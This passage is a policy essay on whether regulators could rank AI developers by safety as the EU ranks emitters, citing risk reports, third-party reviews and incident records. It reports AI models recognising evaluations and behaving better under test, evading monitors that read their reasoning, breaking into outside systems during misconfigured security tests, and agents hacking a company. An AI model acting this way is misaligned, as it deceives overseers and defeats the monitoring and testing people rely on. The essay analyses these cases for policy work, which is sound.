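A company can therefore improve its grade partly through paperwork. The institute lists steps that would raise scores with "relatively modest effort", and for Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba these include publishing a full safety framework. A framework can change how a company behaves, but the company can also rewrite it. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat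 from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The same problem arises when plants in the EU ETS write climate-neutrality plans to avoid a penalty, but their later emissions at least show whether the plans worked.

Critics have also attacked Anthropic's first place. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that the company faces questions about whether its technology helped to target a girls' school in Iran, where a missile strike killed around 120 children. Amodei did not know how the military had used the system and said that a human had made the final decision. The experts criticised Anthropic's military work, yet its grade for current harms rose from C+ to B−, on a slightly longer list of indicators. To give a company a single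 safety score, assessors have to weigh such a case against better filters or fuller disclosure, and reasonable people will weigh them differently, whereas measuring a tonne of CO2 requires no such judgement.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how likely the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally were to start operating outside their developer's control. This question is closer to the harm a regulator cares about than a count of published policies. But the study was a pilot with four participants and did not produce a ranking.

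### Estimates of risk instead of tonnes

A verifier can check a cement plant's emissions against its fuel bills and the chemistry of limestone. The most serious harms from AI have not happened, so a regulator would have to rank developers by estimates of how likely those harms are.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, gives an idea of what a regulator would have to work with. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, describes three kinds of catastrophic risk. The report treats one of them, misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend), more formally than the others, but still states its conclusions in words. For example, it says that models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". If another developer also called its risk low, a regulator could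 not tell from these words which company to rank first.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

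METR had more access for its next two reports, both published on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations anyway, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

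Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its tests of how well they work on their own. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company then based its conclusion about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Staff who use a model every day may well know more about it than a test would reveal. But such a survey would be useless for ranking companies, because employees' answers would help decide whether their own employer could grow.

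Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra also notes that it is hard to tell whether a company has made a model safer or has only trained it to do well on the tests. The EU needed years to write the rules for measuring emissions, even though chemists already understood what it was measuring.

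### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can pick up signs that it is in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It may then behave better than it would in real use, whereas a kiln runs the same way during an inspection unless its operator interferes.

In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) described safety tests of two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that both did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be right, but we can't tell from the scores, because nobody knows how much the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour.

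A simple model shows what this could do to a ranking. Assume that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and normally otherwise. Then:

measured rate of misbehaviour = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If one developer's model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks but behaves well in the 90 percent of tests it recognises, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.2 percent. A competitor's model that misbehaves in 0.5 percent of real tasks and recognises only 20 percent of tests has a measured rate of 0.4 percent. The competitor's model therefore ranks lower on safety, even though it misbehaves a quarter as often in real tasks.

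Regulators could instead look at how models behave in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and deployment, along with fixed tests and audits designed to provoke bad behaviour, and explains each method's limits. Monitoring real use reduces the problem of models recognising tests, but each company has different customers and different monitors, so the figures would be hard to compare.

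Counting serious incidents has a similar weakness, because the count depends on how hard a company looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It found the fourth only because it was gathering transcripts for METR and noticed that the scan had missed some. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as severe. If incidents had determined Anthropic's rank, it would have had a good reason to stop after the first scan.

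A developer's incident record also depends on luck. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton, who left to join METR, describes an attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He writes that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe partly through luck. Suppose one developer has a 10 percent chance of a serious incident each year and another has a 20 percent chance. In 72 percent of years, neither has one. The riskier developer alone has an incident in 18 percent of years, and the safer one alone in 8 percent. A regulator would need many years of records to rank them reliably, and by then both would be training very different models.

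OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and Mowshowitz praises the disclosure. If a ranking decided which companies may train models, such a disclosure could keep a company from training its next one. Operators in the EU ETS also have reasons to distort their figures, but independent verifiers and national authorities check them.

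### Safe because it is weak

The EU benchmarks compare plants by emissions per tonne of product, so a small plant does not rank as clean just because it makes little. AI has no obvious counterpart to the tonne of product. Suppose a developer with 1 billion users has ten serious incidents in a year, and one with 10 million users has one. The larger developer has a tenth as many incidents per user but ten times as many in total. Dividing by users makes some sense for harms such as bad medical advice, but very little for a catastrophe, because a single one matters however many users the developer has.

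If the regulator skipped the division and ranked developers by total risk, the least capable developer would tend to come first, because a weak model cannot do much damage. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

That is a serious problem if the prize is permission to train something stronger. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, enough capability to cause it, and safeguards that fail:

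risk = chance of misalignment × chance of sufficient capability × chance that safeguards fail

Multiplying chances of 10, 1 and 50 percent gives a risk of 0.05 percent. If the next model is much more capable and the second figure rises from 1 to 50 percent, the risk becomes 2.5 percent, fifty times as high, although the company is as careful as before. Unlike a clean cement plant, which stays clean when it expands, a developer that earned its rank with a weak model may lose the basis for that rank by using the reward to build a more capable one.

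Ranking developers by how safe they are at a given level of capability would avoid this. But someone would have to define the levels, and the definition could determine who leads, as with pellets and sinter. AI companies would argue over whether a chatbot and a team of coding agents belong on the same curve.

### Ten developers and two rules

If there are ten AI developers, the top ten percent is one company, just as it was one installation for the EU products with the fewest installations. A ranking then works only if that company is safe enough.

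Ten invented developers, A to J, each want to train a new model. Assume for now that the regulator knows each one's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The relative standard lets the safest ten percent train, while the absolute limit lets any developer train if its risk is at most 0.5 percent. The table shows each developer's percentage risk today, after all ten have become five times safer, and after a race has made them all twice as risky.

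| Developer | Today | Five times safer | Twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| E | 2.0 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| F | 2.5 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| G | 3.0 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| H | 4.0 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| I | 6.0 | 1.20 | 12.0 |
| J | 8.0 | 1.60 | 16.0 |
| May train under the relative standard | A | A | A |
| May train under the absolute limit | none | A to F | none |
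| Combined risk under the relative standard | 0.8 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| Combined risk under the absolute limit | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |

The result is the same if the standard is the average of the top ten percent, as in the EU, because that average is A's own figure. A keeps its permission when its risk doubles because every other developer's risk has doubled too. In the real index, Anthropic could have lost 0.37 points in July and still finished first.

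The top-ranked developer may also not be safe enough. The Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety. Mowshowitz writes of Anthropic that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires. This matters less in the EU ETS, because the system caps total emissions regardless of how the best installations perform.

The absolute limit also has a weakness, because it caps each company's risk but not the total. In the middle column, six developers pass, and together they are about eleven times as risky as A alone. If the regulator also capped the combined risk at 0.5 percent, it could admit A and B but not C. Ranking is useful here for allocating the room under the combined cap among developers that have already met the individual limit.

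Small probabilities add up almost like tonnes of emissions, but developers could not trade shares of a total risk budget because nobody could measure how much risk each had taken. No later payment would make up for a catastrophe either. The risks are also unlikely to be independent, since several companies may use the same flawed training method.

### If the estimates are wrong

In reality, the regulator would know these risks only roughly. Suppose that about two-thirds of its estimates fall between half and twice the true figure, with errors normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and centered on that figure. That would be remarkably good for a field without settled methods, but B would still appear safer than A about 45 percent of the time, so the regulator's choice between them would be little better than chance.

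The same errors affect the limit. At today's risks nobody should pass, but A would have a 25 percent chance of passing with an estimate at or below 0.5 percent, and the chance that at least one of the ten passes wrongly is about half. The regulator could cut that chance to well under 1 percent by requiring an estimate of at most 0.1 percent, but then a developer with a true risk of 0.3 percent, which should pass, would usually fail. A limit still lets the regulator choose which mistake to make more often, while a pure ranking always lets someone through, however poor the estimates.

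### Developers abroad and open models

AI has a counterpart to carbon leakage. If a regulator holds back a careful developer, its customers, staff and investors may go to a less careful one in another country. Suppose the regulator stops A, which has a risk of 0.8 percent, and a foreign developer grows faster as a result, raising its own risk from 3 to 4 percent. The combined risk rises slightly, from about 3.8 to 4 percent. If the foreign developer's risk stays at 3 percent, stopping A clearly reduces the combined risk. The outcome depends on how strongly competitors abroad respond, and studies of factories are a poor guide to that because models and researchers move far more easily than kilns.

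According to the Future of Life Institute, some of the developers that weakened their pledges to pause now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Mowshowitz's account of a dispute over Anthropic's record includes a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". This concern has some merit, since a company that pauses alone may lose influence without slowing anyone else. But if every company is free to go ahead as soon as one competitor does, the least cautious company determines how fast they all move.

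A legal exemption for competitiveness could have the same effect. Nearly all industrial emissions in the EU ETS come from sectors on the carbon-leakage list. Leading AI developers have foreign competitors, so all ten invented developers would probably qualify for an exemption too. If all ten then trained their models, their combined risk today would be about 26 percent a year, compared with zero under the limit. Sectors on the EU's list are still subject to the emissions cap, whereas exempt AI developers would not be subject to the safety limit.

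It would also be hard to target. Of the three companies that received failing grades in July, one was from the United States, one from China and one from Europe, so a government could not assume that its own developers were the careful ones. Mistral, the European company, came last even though the EU regulates AI more strictly than most governments do.

The AI equivalent of the EU's carbon charge on imports would be to require foreign developers to meet the same limit before they sell in the home market. This could work for models that run on a company's own servers, where a regulator can block access or fine the provider. It works badly for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter them. A regulator can't recall these copies, and the original developer's rank is a poor guide to what others do with them. A limit would therefore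 have to apply before the developer publishes the model, at least in the countries that agree to it.

Liability law might reward safety without any ranking. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its models cause even if it had not been negligent. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that this might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that responsibility could fall on either the developer or the buyer, so it is also unclear who should pay. For ordinary harms, an advantage of liability is that it depends on what actually happened, much as a carbon price does. But a company could not pay for a catastrophe it caused, so liability cannot replace a limit for catastrophic harms.

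### What ranking could still do

The best case for ranking is based on competition. Benton argues that every leading developer underinvests in safety because falling behind is too damaging. If safer companies could train sooner, some of that pressure would encourage safety instead. A company that now sees six months of extra testing as a delay might see it as the way to get ahead of its rivals. A fixed limit gives developers that already meet it no comparable reason to keep improving.

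Amodei adds that a responsible company has far more influence if it is also at the frontier. As evidence that Anthropic means it, he lists sacrifices the company has made, including support for state AI laws and strict filters against biological weapons. A scheme that let the safest company lead would fit this argument well. Anthropic's critics can point, for example, to compute deals worth $500 billion and a safety policy that no longer commits the company to stop on its own. Both accounts may be accurate, which suggests that a company can set a good example and speed up the race at the same time. A ranking that rewarded the good example with more room to race would not resolve that conflict.

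A regulator also needs to know less about risk to rank developers than to set a limit. Experts who cannot say whether a developer's risk is 0.1 or 1 percent may still agree that a company with outside testing and protected whistleblowers is better run than one with neither. A relative standard rises as companies find better methods. Lawmakers may leave a fixed standard unchanged for years, or they may weaken it under pressure, as the EU did with its heat and fuel benchmarks.

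A regulator could get these advantages without using permission to train as the reward. It could require every developer to adopt practices that the leading developers have already shown to be feasible, such as giving outside evaluators access or searching all relevant transcripts for incidents. This would use the sounder part of the EU's method, and the regulator wouldn't have to decide whether a company with 2.66 points is really safer than one with 2.28.

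Smaller rewards, such as faster review or preference in government contracts, would also do less damage if the ranking were wrong. Even these would need some care, because a developer that found a better way to monitor its models would have a reason to keep it from competitors, who could use it to take first place. Helping others improve is often the most useful thing a developer can do in safety research, so the ranking could discourage valuable work, much as a short benchmark curve can penalize its leader for improving.
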